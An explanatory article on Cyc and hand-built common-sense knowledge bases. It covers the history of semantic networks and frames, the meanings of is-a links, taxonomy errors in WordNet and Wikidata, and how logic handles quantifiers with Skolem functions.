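# Cyc and hand-built common-sense knowledge bases

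## What a common-sense knowledge base is, and why people set out to write one by hand

A common-sense knowledge base is a collection of statements about everyday matters that people take for granted, written formally so that a program can reason with them. The best-known example is Cyc. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, and logicians and programmers extended it by hand for four decades.

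The statements are ones that people use constantly but almost never say. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show where much of Cyc's content came from with this example: "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know at once that "its" refers to the horse, and most never notice that it could have meant the barn. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn, although the grammar is the same. So readers must also be relying on the knowledge that horses have heads, barns don't, and barns have roofs. They would accept just as readily that a horse has one head and keeps it for life, that two horses never share a head, and that the head joins the body at the top of the neck and faces forward.

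Reference books are a poor place to look for such facts. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) introduced the project in *CYC* and described common sense as what an encyclopedia would assume its reader already knew, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Lenat (1995) gave more examples in *CYC*: nobody eats while asleep, we can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Lenat remarked that saying these things aloud to another adult would probably confuse or insult them.

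### Assertions, rules and inference

A program gains nothing from the English sentence "horses have heads" unless it can already understand English. Cyc's writers therefore use formal logic, in which the shape of a statement alone fixes what follows from it. One such statement in a knowledge base is an assertion. The simplest kind consists of a predicate, which stands for a property or a relation, and the names of the things it applies to:

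Horse(Dobbin)

This assertion means that Dobbin is a horse. For general statements the writer needs variables, letters that stand for things without naming any particular one, and two quantifiers: ∀, "for every", and ∃, "there exists". With an arrow for "if … then" and ∧ for "and", two general facts about horses and animals become:

∀x (Horse(x) → Animal(x))

∀x (Animal(x) → ∃y (Head(y) ∧ partOf(y, x)))

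The second line means that for every x, if x is an animal, then there is a y that is a head and is part of x. Assertions of this if-then form are called rules.

The order of the quantifiers in a logical formula can change its meaning. Lenat and Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The grammar is identical, but all Swedes have the same king and they do not all have the same mother. In logic, the first sentence becomes "there exists an x such that, for every Swede y, x is y's king", and the second becomes "for every Swede y, there exists an x such that x is y's mother". An English speaker picks the right reading from knowledge of families and monarchies. A program working from the formula doesn't need that knowledge to pick a reading, because the person who wrote the formula already chose one.

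Inference means deriving new statements from those already in the knowledge base. From Horse(Dobbin) and the first rule, a program derives Animal(Dobbin). From that and the second rule, it derives that Dobbin has a head, a fact nobody typed in.

The knowledge base also needs a rule that no barn has a head as a part. Having no statement about barns with heads isn't enough, because failing to derive a statement is different from deriving its opposite. Lenat and Marcus include the ability to distinguish the two among their requirements for a trustworthy reasoner. With the rules about animals and barns, a program can conclude that the wet head is not the barn's.

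A knowledge base is separate from the program that draws conclusions from it. Weida (1991) calls this program an interpreter in the survey *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Definitional Taxonomies*, and notes that a collection of declarative statements is useless without one. An ideal interpreter would return everything that follows from the knowledge base, but interpreters at the time returned only part of it.

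Before writing any assertions, the writers of a knowledge base also have to decide which categories and relations it will use. "Animals have heads", for example, requires a category of animals, a category of heads and a relation of being a part. The full set of these categories and relations is the knowledge base's ontology, and a well-chosen one saves a great deal of writing. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a program that should be able to work out that no moose is a mouse. Writing a separate statement for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living things would take about a hundred million statements. Cyc's writers instead adopted the Linnaean classification of species and added one rule, which is to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one falls under the other.

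The rule about heads includes the word "assume" because it has exceptions. Two-headed calves are born now and then, and Cerberus had three heads. Almost all of Cyc's rules hold only by default, meaning that they apply unless something known contradicts them. The ordinary ∀ of logic, which means "for every", allows no exceptions.

### Logic, networks and frames

The idea of giving a program common sense in this way is 25 years older than Cyc. In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a program called the advice taker. People would improve its behaviour by telling it things in sentences of logic instead of rewriting its code. McCarthy said that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. For example, a program that could repeat "horses have heads" but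 could not deduce that a horse named Dobbin has a head would fail this test.

M. Ross Quillian, a doctoral student of Herbert Simon's, came to the subject from psychology. Quillian (1966), in *Semantic Memory*, asked how a person's memory might store the meanings of words so that the person could later answer questions nobody had foreseen. His answer was a semantic network, in which nodes stand for concepts and labelled links connect them. Each meaning of a word has one main node, which heads a small diagram of its definition. "Food", for example, is defined roughly as what a living being has to take in to stay alive and grow. In its diagram, the nodes for "living" and "grow" are pointers to the main nodes of those concepts, which head diagrams of their own. Every concept in the network gets its meaning from its connections with others, so none is basic. Quillian's program compared two words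 by following links outward from both until the paths met, then put the connection into English.

A trained adult, the "coder", built Quillian's network mostly by hand, from dictionary entries and the general knowledge anyone needs to understand a dictionary. Quillian did not try to explain how people acquire this knowledge. Researchers were thus coding knowledge by hand well before Cyc, though on a far smaller scale.

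One of Quillian's link types joined a concept to a wider class that contains it, and later networks made this link their backbone. Weida's survey has a typical specimen. An is-a link runs from Clyde to elephant and another from elephant to animal. The colour grey hangs on the elephant node, so a program that wants to know Clyde's colour climbs one link and finds it there. (The two is-a links in this little diagram do not mean the same thing, a problem that took the field years to sort out.)

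Marvin Minsky, McCarthy's colleague in the early days of the field, wanted to represent knowledge in bigger units. *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974) argues that most theories of thinking had used pieces too small and too separate to explain the speed of common sense. Minsky's alternative was the frame, a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party or a visit to a typical living room. A frame has slots, and each slot can set conditions on what fills it, such as being a person or an object of sufficient value. Most slots have default values, so a program that calls up the birthday-party frame can assume many things it hasn't been told about a particular party, and drop any of those assumptions when better information arrives.

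Minsky thought that defaults would often make quantifiers unnecessary, and that traditional logic was poorly suited to realistic problems, in which people start from a rough idea and improve it. He acknowledged that his paper often proposed structures without specifying the processes that would use them, and that he wrote as though it were obvious how the conditions attach to the slots, when it was not. By the time of Weida's survey, frames and semantic networks had merged in practice, since a slot and its filler amount to a labelled link and the node it points to.

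Patrick Hayes continued the logical approach in his 1978 Naive Physics Manifesto, which urged researchers to formalise everyday knowledge of the physical world, including liquids, support, shape and what happens when things move. He wanted the theory to cover the whole range of everyday phenomena in reasonable detail and within one common framework. It also had to include many facts about each concept, because a symbol that occurs in only a few statements could mean almost anything. Hayes wanted researchers to put off programming until the theory was largely complete. In his view, the small compromises that get a program running spoil the representation, and once the program runs, its author believes the representation was right. He imagined a committee that would divide the work by topic and meet from time to time to fit the parts together. The committee never met; the project was large,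 and most researchers were busy with other work.

### Why Lenat started Cyc

Lenat had two reasons for taking on something larger still, and both came out of programs that had worked well up to a point.

The first concerned expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge, often as a collection of if-then rules. By the early 1980s some of them performed impressively within their subjects, but outside those subjects they were what researchers called brittle. Lenat and colleagues opened their 1985 paper by quoting McCarthy's observation that such systems are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and "usually do not recognize their own limitations". This can lead to absurd answers. Suppose someone describes a rusting car to a program for diagnosing skin diseases, and enters reddish-brown spots that have been spreading for a year. If the program's rules are all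 about diseases, nothing in them excludes a car as a patient, so it may well return a diagnosis.

According to Lenat and colleagues, people whose expert knowledge fails them in an unfamiliar situation fall back, a little reluctantly, on more general knowledge, which is weaker but applies almost anywhere. They also draw analogies to distant subjects. A doctor who is stuck may think of the disease as an enemy, and so come up with the plan to "contain the infection". In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat later called these two abilities the Breadth Hypothesis and presented them alongside a Knowledge Principle, that a program must know a great deal about the world it operates in to do a complex task well.

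The second reason was Lenat's own research. Between 1975 and 1984 he had worked on two discovery programs, AM and EURISKO. AM started with elementary ideas about sets and a stock of heuristics, rules of thumb about which ideas are worth pursuing, and reached the concepts of numbers and then primes. EURISKO could also revise its heuristics. Both programs produced striking results early on, but fewer and fewer as they moved away from the material their starting rules suited.

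In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) asked why learning programs such as EURISKO don't keep going until they are generally intelligent. He explained that learning happens at the fringe of what the learner already knows, so a program that knows little has little to build on. He estimated that EURISKO held about ten thousand items and a six-year-old child about a billion. He gave no derivation for the second figure, but his argument would hold even if that figure were far off.

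Lenat saw two ways to close the gap. One was to work out everything that evolution has built into a newborn child, put it into a machine with a suitable body, and raise the machine like a child, including sending it to kindergarten. The other, which he called priming the pump, was to have people write one immense knowledge base containing the tens of millions of things that a newspaper writer can assume every reader knows.

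Lenat argued in 1995 that a program could not get common sense just by reading newspapers, because understanding them already requires it. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. A program that cannot tell whom "they" refers to will learn the wrong things from the text. Machine learning had the same problem, since it also needed some knowledge to start from, and Lenat saw no way to supply that knowledge except by writing a large number of assertions by hand.

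The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. The example of the horse and the barn makes it hard to deny that readers depend on a mass of unstated knowledge. The claim that people must type that knowledge in first rests on the belief that a program cannot extract from text what the text leaves unsaid. Lenat held that statistics about which words occur together do not settle cases like that of the police and the demonstrators, but language models, which learn from statistical patterns in text, now resolve such pronouns routinely. Writers may never state that horses have heads, but they mention horses' heads often enough for a program to learn it. In 1984 nobody had the text or the computing power to find this out, and Lenat's judgement about the methods then available was reasonable.

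Lenat began work in September 1984 with Mary Shepherd at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research company in Austin, Texas. The plan had three steps. First, people would spend about ten years writing the knowledge base by hand. The system would then have enough knowledge to learn mostly by reading, with human teachers choosing graded texts, asking questions and helping it with the hard parts. Third, once it had taken in what people had already written, it would do its own research and add to human knowledge. For the first step, Lenat and his colleagues chose a language of frames and slots, with the categories in a hierarchy from general to specific.

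## What an is-a link can mean

A program that finds the colour of Clyde the elephant by climbing is-a links can reach nonsense in the same way:

Clyde is an elephant.

The elephant is a species.

Therefore, Clyde is a species.

Both premises are acceptable. (Zoologists count three living species of elephant, but replacing "elephant" with "Asian elephant" gives an equally absurd result.) The pattern looks acceptable too, since "Clyde is an elephant, an elephant is an animal, therefore Clyde is an animal" is correct. If every link has the same label, a program cannot accept one conclusion and reject the other.

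### Individuals, classes and classes of classes

The English words "is a" cover two relations here. Clyde is an individual, and "elephant" is a class, the usual word in this field for a category that has members. The relation between them is instance-of. Between elephant and animal the relation is subclass-of, which means that every member of the first class is also a member of the second. The members of the class "species" are not animals at all. They are classes of animals, such as the lion and the house sparrow, so elephant is a member and Clyde isn't. With separate names for the two relations, the facts become:

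instanceOf(Clyde, Elephant)

subclassOf(Elephant, Animal)

instanceOf(Elephant, Species)

A program can now treat different pairs of links differently.

| First link | Second link | What follows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| instance-of | subclass-of | instance-of | Clyde, elephant, animal: Clyde is an animal |
| subclass-of | subclass-of | subclass-of | Elephant, mammal, animal: elephants are animals |
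| instance-of | instance-of | nothing | Clyde, elephant, species |
| subclass-of | instance-of | nothing | Circus elephant, elephant, species |

A chain of is-a links is safe to follow if it has at most one instance-of link, at the start, and then any number of subclass-of links. Similarly, a football player belongs to a club and the club belongs to a league, but the player is not a member of the league, because its members are clubs. Properties must also be attached at the right level, so weight is recorded for Clyde and total population for the species.

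Longer chains of instance-of links can be correct, as long as nobody combines the links to conclude, for example, that a particular lion is a species. Dadalto and colleagues describe one such chain in *Evidence of large-scale conceptual disarray in multi-level taxonomies in Wikidata*. Wikidata is a free knowledge graph that anyone can edit, and a knowledge graph stores its facts as triples of subject, relation and object. In the chain, Cecil, a lion that a trophy hunter killed in Zimbabwe in 2015, is an instance of lion, lion is an instance of species, and species is an instance of taxonomic rank.

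Each class in this chain has an order, as defined by Patel-Schneider and Doğan (2024) in *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes*. Individuals have order zero. A first-order class has no classes among its instances, a second-order class has only first-order classes as instances, and so on. Lion is therefore first-order, species second-order and taxonomic rank third-order. An instance-of link goes up exactly one order. A subclass-of link stays at the same order, because the members of the narrower class are also members of the wider one, and both classes must be one order above those members. So no class of fixed order can have the same thing as both an instance and a subclass. A few very general classes, such as "entity", contain things of every order and are exempt.

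### Woods and the meaning of links

Early networks mixed many more relations than these two. In *What's in a Link*, Woods (1975) complained that there was no theory of semantic networks. Researchers drew nodes and links, gave the links English names and relied on readers' intuition to work out what they meant. A program has no such intuition, so Woods demanded that anyone who presents a network notation also state what each kind of link means.

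Suppose the node for John has a link HEIGHT to "6 feet" and a link HIT to the node for Mary. We read the first as "John's height is 6 feet", but reading the second the same way gives "John's hit is Mary". A program that draws conclusions from this network has to treat HEIGHT as an attribute of John and HIT as something John did to someone. A designer can instead declare that HEIGHT stands for the relation "has a height equal to", so that both links are relations between two nodes, but the designer still has to write that decision into the program.

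Even the HEIGHT link alone is hard to define. To store "John's height is greater than 6 feet", most people would put "greater than 6 feet" at the end of the link, so that the link points to a condition instead of a value. "John's height is greater than Sue's" doesn't fit either format. It needs one node for John's height, another for Sue's, and a "greater than" relation between them. Each change looks like a small extension but alters the meaning of every HEIGHT link in the network.

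Woods held that stating a meaning required truth conditions, not just a definition in English. Truth conditions are the circumstances in which a statement is true and those in which it is false. He wanted them expressed as procedures that a machine could carry out, though he allowed that such a procedure would sometimes return no answer.

Woods also distinguished links used to assert a fact, which he called assertional, from links used to build a description, which he called structural. The HIT link is assertional. The nodes for John and Mary already stand for two people, and the link adds a claim about them. "John sold Mary a book" has three participants, too many for one link, so the network gets a new node for the sale, with structural links from it to selling, to John as the seller, to Mary as the recipient and to the book. Together these links determine what the new node stands for,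 but none of them is a claim by itself.

The same drawing can often be read either way. A node with one link to "telephone" and another to "black" might represent the concept of a black telephone, in which case both links are structural. Or it might record that telephones are black, in which case the second link is assertional. (Whether that means all telephones or only some is a separate difficulty that Woods also took up.) The difference matters when someone asks the program whether Ann owns a black telephone. The program has to build a description of a black telephone to search for one, and it shouldn't store the assertion that telephones are black as a result.

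A network can also fail to distinguish descriptions from assertions. Suppose it just attaches two facts to the node for a dog: it bit the man, and it had rabies. The network doesn't show which fact identifies the dog and which is being asserted about it, so "The dog that bit the man had rabies" looks the same as "The dog that had rabies bit the man." Woods suggested adding a link, EGO, from each node to a specification of what the node represents. In the first sentence, the bite would go under EGO and the rabies would be an added fact.

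### Brachman's catalogue

*What is-a is and isn't* (Brachman, 1983) catalogues the meanings that network designers had given the is-a link. In some uses the link connects two general concepts, and in others it connects a general concept with an individual.

| Meaning | What the link states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Two general concepts** | | |
| Subset | One set lies inside another | The set of elephants is part of the set of animals |
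| Generalization | If one predicate is true of a thing, so is the other | If something is a pet, it is an animal |
| Kind-of | One natural kind falls under another | The elephant is a kind of mammal |
| Conceptual containment | One concept is part of the definition of another | A widow is a woman whose spouse has died |
| Role value restriction | Whatever fills a slot must be of a given type | The holder of a driving licence is a person |
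| Set and characteristic type | A concept characterizes the members of a set | The set of all elephants and the concept "elephant" |
| **An individual and a general concept** | | |
| Set membership | An individual belongs to a set | Clyde belongs to the set of elephants |
| Predication | A predicate is true of an individual | Elephant(Clyde) |
| Conceptual containment | A general concept helps to describe an individual | The mayor of Paris is a mayor |
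| Abstraction | A general type becomes an individual that one can talk about | "The elephant" in "The elephant is a species" |

Some of these differences hardly affect what a program may conclude. Subset and generalization usually come to the same thing, though one is stated in terms of sets and the other in terms of predicates. Other differences matter more. "Every coin in this drawer is copper" may be a true generalization, but being copper isn't part of what it means to be a coin in the drawer, and someone could add a silver one. No change in the world can produce an exception to "a widow is a woman". The argument about Clyde depends on the difference in the last row. In "Clyde is an elephant", the word "elephant" describes Clyde, while in "the elephant is a species" it names a single thing, the type.

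Brachman proposed breaking is-a into the components of its meaning and building representation languages from those. Someone linking elephant to mammal would then have to specify, for instance, whether the link asserts something or only contributes to a description, and whether it covers every elephant or just the typical one. The label is-a had let people skip these choices and had hidden differences between systems whose diagrams looked similar.

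### Separate relations in Cyc

By 1990, when Lenat and colleagues published a report on Cyc's first five years, Cyc's designers had made the most important of these separations. Classes are called collections in Cyc. One relation connects a collection with its elements (instance-of), and another, genls, connects it with the wider collections that contain it (subclass-of).

Cyc also has collections whose elements are collections. One is PersonType, whose elements are types of people, such as Plumber. If Joe is a plumber, he is an element of Plumber, and Plumber is an element of PersonType. Joe is not an element of PersonType, just as Clyde is not a species. Plumber is also a subset of Person, so Joe is a person.

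Cyc's predicates are also typed, so each accepts only certain kinds of arguments. The predicate for weight applies to physical objects, so Cyc accepts a weight for a particular chair but rejects one for the collection Chair, which is abstract. To state what chairs weigh, a user has to write a rule about the elements of Chair. Cyc therefore catches many confusions between a class and its members as soon as someone enters them.

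A check on argument types can't catch every such mistake, though. Suppose someone writes that Plumber is a subset of PersonType, when it is an element. Both are collections, and genls relates collections, so the assertion passes the check. The mistake shows only when a program derives that Joe, a plumber, is an element of PersonType and hence a collection, and another assertion rules out a person being a collection.

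### Testing a subclass link

Designers who distinguish the two relations can still misplace classes. In *Ontological Analysis of Taxonomic Relationships*, Guarino and Welty (2000) assumed that the subclass link means ∀x (A(x) → B(x)) and examined the classes it connects. Their method, later known as OntoClean, uses the philosophical notions of essence, identity, unity and dependence. Their main example is the pair person and student.

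Essence concerns whether a thing could stop belonging to a class and still exist. Person is a rigid class because anyone who is a person is one in every possible situation. Student is anti-rigid because every student could exist without being a student. An anti-rigid class can therefore never stand above a rigid one in the hierarchy.

A subclass link has to hold in general, not only in today's records. If everyone on file in a college database happens to be a student, the formula ∀x (Person(x) → Student(x)) is true of the data, but that doesn't make person a subclass of student. If it did, anyone who was a person in every possible situation would also be a student in every possible situation, so no one could ever stop being a student. Student has to be a subclass of person instead.

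Identity concerns how to tell one member of a class from another, and how to recognize the same one later. Asking whether an animal is a dog is a question about membership, while asking whether it is my dog is a question about identity. Fingerprints might identify a person over time, but a registration number identifies a student only within one period of study, because the same person can enrol elsewhere and get another number. The class "student" therefore has to take its lasting identity condition from the class "person".

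This test is more useful for a pair like "organization" and "group of people". Strictly, a group of people stays the same group only while its members stay the same, whereas an organization remains the same organization when its staff leave. These conditions conflict, so "organization" can't be a subclass of "group of people", even though that sounds natural.

Unity concerns what binds the parts of a thing into one whole and excludes everything else. A dog's collar, for example, is not part of the dog. Persons and students are both wholes, so the unity test does not show which should be a subclass of the other. It does rule out making person a subclass of "amount of matter", because Guarino and Welty usually do not treat an amount of matter as a whole of any kind.

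Finally, a class is dependent if its members can belong to it only when something outside them exists. Nobody can be a parent without a child, or a student without a school or a teacher. A person needs a heart, but that doesn't count because the heart is part of the person. A dependent class can't have an independent subclass, which is another reason person can't go under student.

The designer supplies the answers used in these tests. Guarino and Welty remark that our senses and culture ultimately settle whether a cat remains the same cat after it loses its tail, or whether a statue is the same thing as its marble. They don't insist on fingerprints as a criterion of identity either. The method can only show that a hierarchy contradicts its designer's assumptions, so two people with different assumptions may build different hierarchies that both pass.

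### Errors in WordNet and Wikidata

WordNet, a lexical database of English from Princeton University, links specific words to more general ones, such as "cat" to "mammal". Its makers designed it as a dictionary and thesaurus for people, but artificial intelligence researchers often used its noun hierarchy as an ontology. Until version 2.1, in 2005, it had the Clyde problem, because it used the same link to connect two general nouns as it did to connect the name of an individual person or place to a general noun. Dadalto and colleagues mention two projects that analysed WordNet's upper levels and proposed corrections, one with OntoClean and the other with DOLCE, an ontology of very general categories.

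Wikidata is a harder test of whether separate relations are enough, because its editors can use both "instance of" and "subclass of", and many choose the wrong one or use both. In a copy of the data from September 2020, Dadalto and colleagues found 2,035,434 pairs in which one item was an instance of the other and also its subclass, either directly or through a chain. A study from early 2016 had counted 15,177 such pairs.

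Two classes, gene and protein, account for about 85 per cent of the 2020 total, largely because people and bots copied whole scientific databases into Wikidata without deciding whether the entries were individuals or classes. The human gene TP53, for example, was both an instance of gene and a subclass of protein-coding gene, which is a subclass of gene. Dadalto and colleagues think the subclass link is the wrong one. They suggest that nobody noticed because Wikidata has no entries for the individual copies of TP53 in cells, so no absurd conclusions about those copies appeared.

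Wikidata listed Frank Hilker as an instance of mayor, mayor as a subclass of public office, and public office as a subclass of position. By the rules for these links, Frank Hilker is therefore a position. The mistake is the same as in the argument about Clyde, but here it is in the data. Mayor was entered as a subclass of position when it should be an instance.

Some cases are not mistakes. French is both an instance and a subclass of language, and there is a reason for each link. It is one language among others, and it is also a class of varieties that includes Quebec French and Swiss French. Dadalto and colleagues would give it two entries, one for each role.

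As a remedy, Wikidata's editors borrowed the classes "first-order class", "second-order class" and so on from OpenCyc, a public version of part of Cyc's ontology, so that people could mark the order of a class explicitly. It didn't help much. Of the two million faulty pairs, 770,638 involved a class that someone had marked this way. For example, computer science was both an instance and a subclass of academic discipline, which was marked "second-order class". Many editors have never heard of Cyc's scheme, and Wikidata doesn't stop them from contradicting it. Wikidata also leaves its users to work out the consequences of its links, so a contradiction can go unnoticed.

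Patel-Schneider and Doğan searched all of Wikidata in June 2024 and then tried to repair some of the problems they found. They found 6,379 classes that cannot have a fixed order because some item lies both under the class and under one of its instances. In nearly half of them, a single item was responsible. "Human" did not qualify as a first-order class, partly because Wikidata listed several people as instances of themselves. It also listed the couple Bennifer as an instance of Jennifer Lopez.

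Of 120 items that were instances of themselves, 113 should not have been, and those 113 had disturbed the order of 1,171 classes. After Patel-Schneider and Doğan removed these loops and some other bad links, the number of classes that appeared to be of order six or higher fell from 1,413 to 722. The repairs helped less in chemistry and biochemistry, where 3,159 of 3,238 supposed third-order classes also counted as second-order beforehand, and 3,446 of 3,565 did afterwards. Other sources of conflict remained, such as the links that made "protein family" both second-order and third-order.

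Zhao and Takeda (2025) have since reported higher error rates in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*. They drew five random samples of 100 items from each of six fields. In most fields they flagged at least 40 per cent of the items, and in areas such as genetics and geography between 80 and almost 100 per cent. But their test treats a class as faulty if it is an instance of any other meaningful class. It therefore counts the link from lion to species as an error, although the distinction between orders exists to permit exactly that kind of link. The percentages are better read as a measure of how often Wikidata departs from a very strict pattern.

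A class can reasonably have several parents. Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2025), in *A Multi-Axial Mindset for Ontology Design*, defend Wikidata's practice of classifying the same thing in several independent ways. A red pencil can be both a pencil and a red object, and an ontology with one main division at the top has to repeat such distinctions further down. They concede that Wikidata applies its divisions unevenly.

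*WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) counted 4.2 million classes in a copy of Wikidata from May 9, 2026, 93 per cent of them without instances, along with 36 loops and 511,000 redundant links. About six million statements violated the types that Wikidata declares for its properties. Editors can save such statements anyway, and many of them are true. For example, Wikidata flagged the statement that *The Mask* is a notable work of Max, because Max is an animal and the types declared for "notable work" did not cover animals.

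Peng and colleagues also followed the subclass links upward from "film" and arrived at "condition". The path included a link from "video work" (a work with a video component) to "video recording" (a technique for recording moving images). That link was wrong because a work is not a technique, and removing it broke the path. Other paths lead to wrong classes even though no single link is obviously wrong. The link from "book" to "communications media" seems right, and Peng and colleagues accept it, but further links lead from there to "state", which a book is not.

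## Why links and slots were not enough: quantifiers

Even a network with every instance-of and subclass-of link in the right place can fail on quite ordinary general statements. The two sentences about Swedes that Lenat and Marcus compare are enough to show this. The obvious way to draw "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" in a semantic network is with a node for each category and a labelled link between them:

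Swede — HAS-KING → King

Swede — HAS-MOTHER → Mother

Apart from the labels, the drawings are identical. Frames don't help, because a frame for Swedes would just have a "king" slot that takes a king and a "mother" slot that takes a mother. In logic, the order of the quantifiers keeps the two sentences apart:

∃x ∀y (Swede(y) → hasKing(y, x))

∀y ∃x (Swede(y) → hasMother(y, x))

Here hasKing(y, x) means that y has x as king. If ∃x comes first, every Swede must have the same x as king, whereas x can differ from one Swede to the next if ∀y comes first.

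A program that follows the links needs a rule for reading them, and either rule goes wrong on one of the drawings. Suppose it reads both links in the way that suits the king. Then one woman is the mother of every Swede, all Swedes are siblings, and Swedes who marry each other marry a brother or sister. If the woman is Swedish herself, she is also her own mother. (The correct formula for the king has a milder oddity of this kind. Carl XVI Gustaf is a Swede, so he is his own king.)

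Reading both links in the way that suits the mother does less harm, because everybody still has some king even if it is the same king. But this reading leaves out the fact that Swedes share one king. Given that Anna's king is Carl Gustaf, the program can infer nothing about Björn's king, and it can't rule out that Sweden has millions of kings. If it assumes that different Swedes have different kings, it will infer that there are millions.

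Neither formula limits how many kings or mothers a person can have, since ∃ only means "at least one". Lenat and Marcus would put the limit in a separate rule, that people generally don't have two kings at the same time. Otherwise the writers would have to repeat the limit in every assertion about kings.

### Three Swedes and a fourth

It may seem that a network could do without the general statement and simply store facts about individuals:

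hasMother(Anna, Eva)

hasMother(Björn, Karin)

hasMother(Maja, Lena)

Suppose someone adds a fourth Swede, Nils. The three facts don't imply that Nils has a mother, because a statement follows from others only if it is true in every situation where they are, and all three could be true even if Nils had no mother. Similarly, three facts naming Carl Gustaf as the other Swedes' king wouldn't imply that Nils has a king. A program could guess from the three cases, but the network wouldn't record the rule behind the guess.

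Woods rejected the same shortcut for "Every boy has a dog". Attaching a dog to each boy's node works only if the network has a node for every boy in the world, and even then it doesn't cover boys the program hasn't heard about yet. The network also has to represent the general statement as a unit so that someone can deny it. A person can doubt that every Swede has a mother without doubting any of the three facts above.

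A program also cannot count people by counting nodes, because the nodes for Eva and Karin may refer to the same woman, just as "the morning star" and "the evening star" turned out to refer to the same planet.

### Naming things nobody has identified

The statement "there exists an x" is awkward for a program because the program must have a name for x before it can reason further about it. Skolem functions, named after the Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem, provide these names.

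In the formula about the king, ∃x comes first, so the choice of x depends on nothing. We can therefore replace x with a single new name, k, that the knowledge base doesn't use for anything else:

∀y (Swede(y) → hasKing(y, k))

The name k is a constant. It stands for the king, whoever he may be.

Doing the same with the mother would be a mistake, because one constant would again give all Swedes the same mother. There ∃x comes after ∀y, so x may depend on y, and the replacement has to keep track of that. A function does so, since it returns one thing for each y:

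∀y (Swede(y) → hasMother(y, motherOf(y)))

Every variable left in the two formulas is bound by a ∀, so a program can drop the quantifiers and treat each variable as "any". From Swede(Nils) it now derives hasMother(Nils, motherOf(Nils)). The expression motherOf(Nils) names a woman about whom the program has no other information. If she turns out to be Ingrid, the program adds the equation motherOf(Nils) = Ingrid. The function can return the same woman for two people, as it should for siblings.

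Longer formulas work the same way. Woods gives the example ∀x ∃y ∀z ∃w P(x, y, z, w), which becomes P(x, f(x), z, g(x, z)). The function f takes only x because ∃y comes after ∀x but before ∀z, while g takes both x and z because ∃w comes after both. He suspects that ordinary conversation relies on something similar. For example, a speaker can ask whether anyone in the room is from Virginia and then say, "If so, I have a prize for him," where "him" refers to whoever that person turns out to be.

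Skolem functions also expose a problem with the rule about mothers. Suppose the writers extend it to everybody and add that a mother is a person and is older than her child:

∀x (Person(x) → ∃y (Person(y) ∧ hasMother(x, y) ∧ olderThan(y, x)))

If Anna is a person, so is motherOf(Anna). The rule then applies to her too and yields motherOf(motherOf(Anna)), and so on without end. Because of the condition about age, each woman in the line is older than everyone before her. Nobody is older than herself, so no one can appear in the line twice. If the rule has no exceptions and even one person exists, there must therefore have been infinitely many people. Lenat and Marcus use this to show that even a rule that looks this safe must have an exception. Humans evolved gradually from other animals, and no generation was plainly the first, so it is hard to say where the exception falls. Whoever writes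 the rule has to allow for it without being able to identify it.

### How networks treated "every" and "some"

According to Woods, few designers of networks had faced the problem of quantifiers by 1975, and fewer had handled it adequately. The most common method in working systems was to attach the quantifier to the noun like an adjective. Systems using this method represented "Every integer is greater than some integer" as a proposition node linked to two "integer" nodes, one tagged EVERY and the other SOME.

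The tags don't show which choice depends on which. The sentence is true if the second integer can vary with the first, since every integer has another below it. Otherwise, it claims that some integer is smaller than all integers, including itself, which is impossible. Taking the quantifiers in the order of the English words doesn't always give the right reading. In Woods's example "Everybody jumped in some old car that had the keys in it", we picture one car, although "everybody" comes first.

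Numbers add more ambiguity. "Three lookouts saw two boats" can mean that three lookouts together saw a pair of boats. It can also mean that each of the three saw two boats, so there were between two and six boats. Or it can mean that each of two boats was seen by three lookouts, possibly a different three for each. A network with "three" on one node and "two" on the other looks the same in all these cases.

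Woods knew of three methods that would work. The first gives each quantifier a node of its own. The node has links to the kind of quantifier, its variable, the class the variable ranges over, any further restriction and the proposition that the quantifier governs. That proposition may be another quantifier node, so the nesting shows the order:

FOR EVERY y / Swede: FOR SOME x / Person: hasMother(y, x)

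FOR SOME x / Person: FOR EVERY y / Swede: hasKing(y, x)

Woods had used expressions like these in his question-answering systems, and Stuart Shapiro had put them into a network. But they break up the short paths that made networks attractive. In the simplest drawing, one link labelled "see" runs from the lookouts to the boats. With quantifier nodes, the path runs from the lookouts through two quantifiers to the boats, and the seeing is attached to another node. Woods thought that a program might need a separate index to find related facts quickly, which was the original purpose of the links.

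The second method, which Martin Kay had proposed, borrows from Skolem functions. Each node that stands for "some" thing gets links to all the "every" nodes on which it depends. So the node for a Swede's mother has a link to the Swede, and the node for the king has none. This is compact, but it makes denial difficult. Suppose we put "not" in front of hasMother(y, motherOf(y)). The variable y still means "any Swede", so the result is that no Swede has the woman in question as a mother. The correct denial is only that at least one Swede is motherless:

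∃y ∀x (Swede(y) ∧ ¬hasMother(y, x))

where ¬ means "not". In Skolem form, it is now the Swede who becomes a constant and the mother who becomes a free variable. A program therefore has to restore the quantifiers, swap them and convert the formula again before it can store the denial.

The third method uses lambda abstraction, which the logician Alonzo Church devised to turn a sentence with a gap into a predicate. Removing "Nils" from "Nils has a mother" leaves the predicate "has a mother". "Every Swede has a mother" then asserts a relation, FORALL, between the class of Swedes and that predicate. The predicate contains a second relation, FORSOME, between the class of persons and "is the mother of y". As far as Woods knew, nobody had tried this in a network. It requires nodes that stand for predicates, but he expected networks to need those anyway. He admitted that the result was almost the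 first method in another notation.

### Networks that turned into logic

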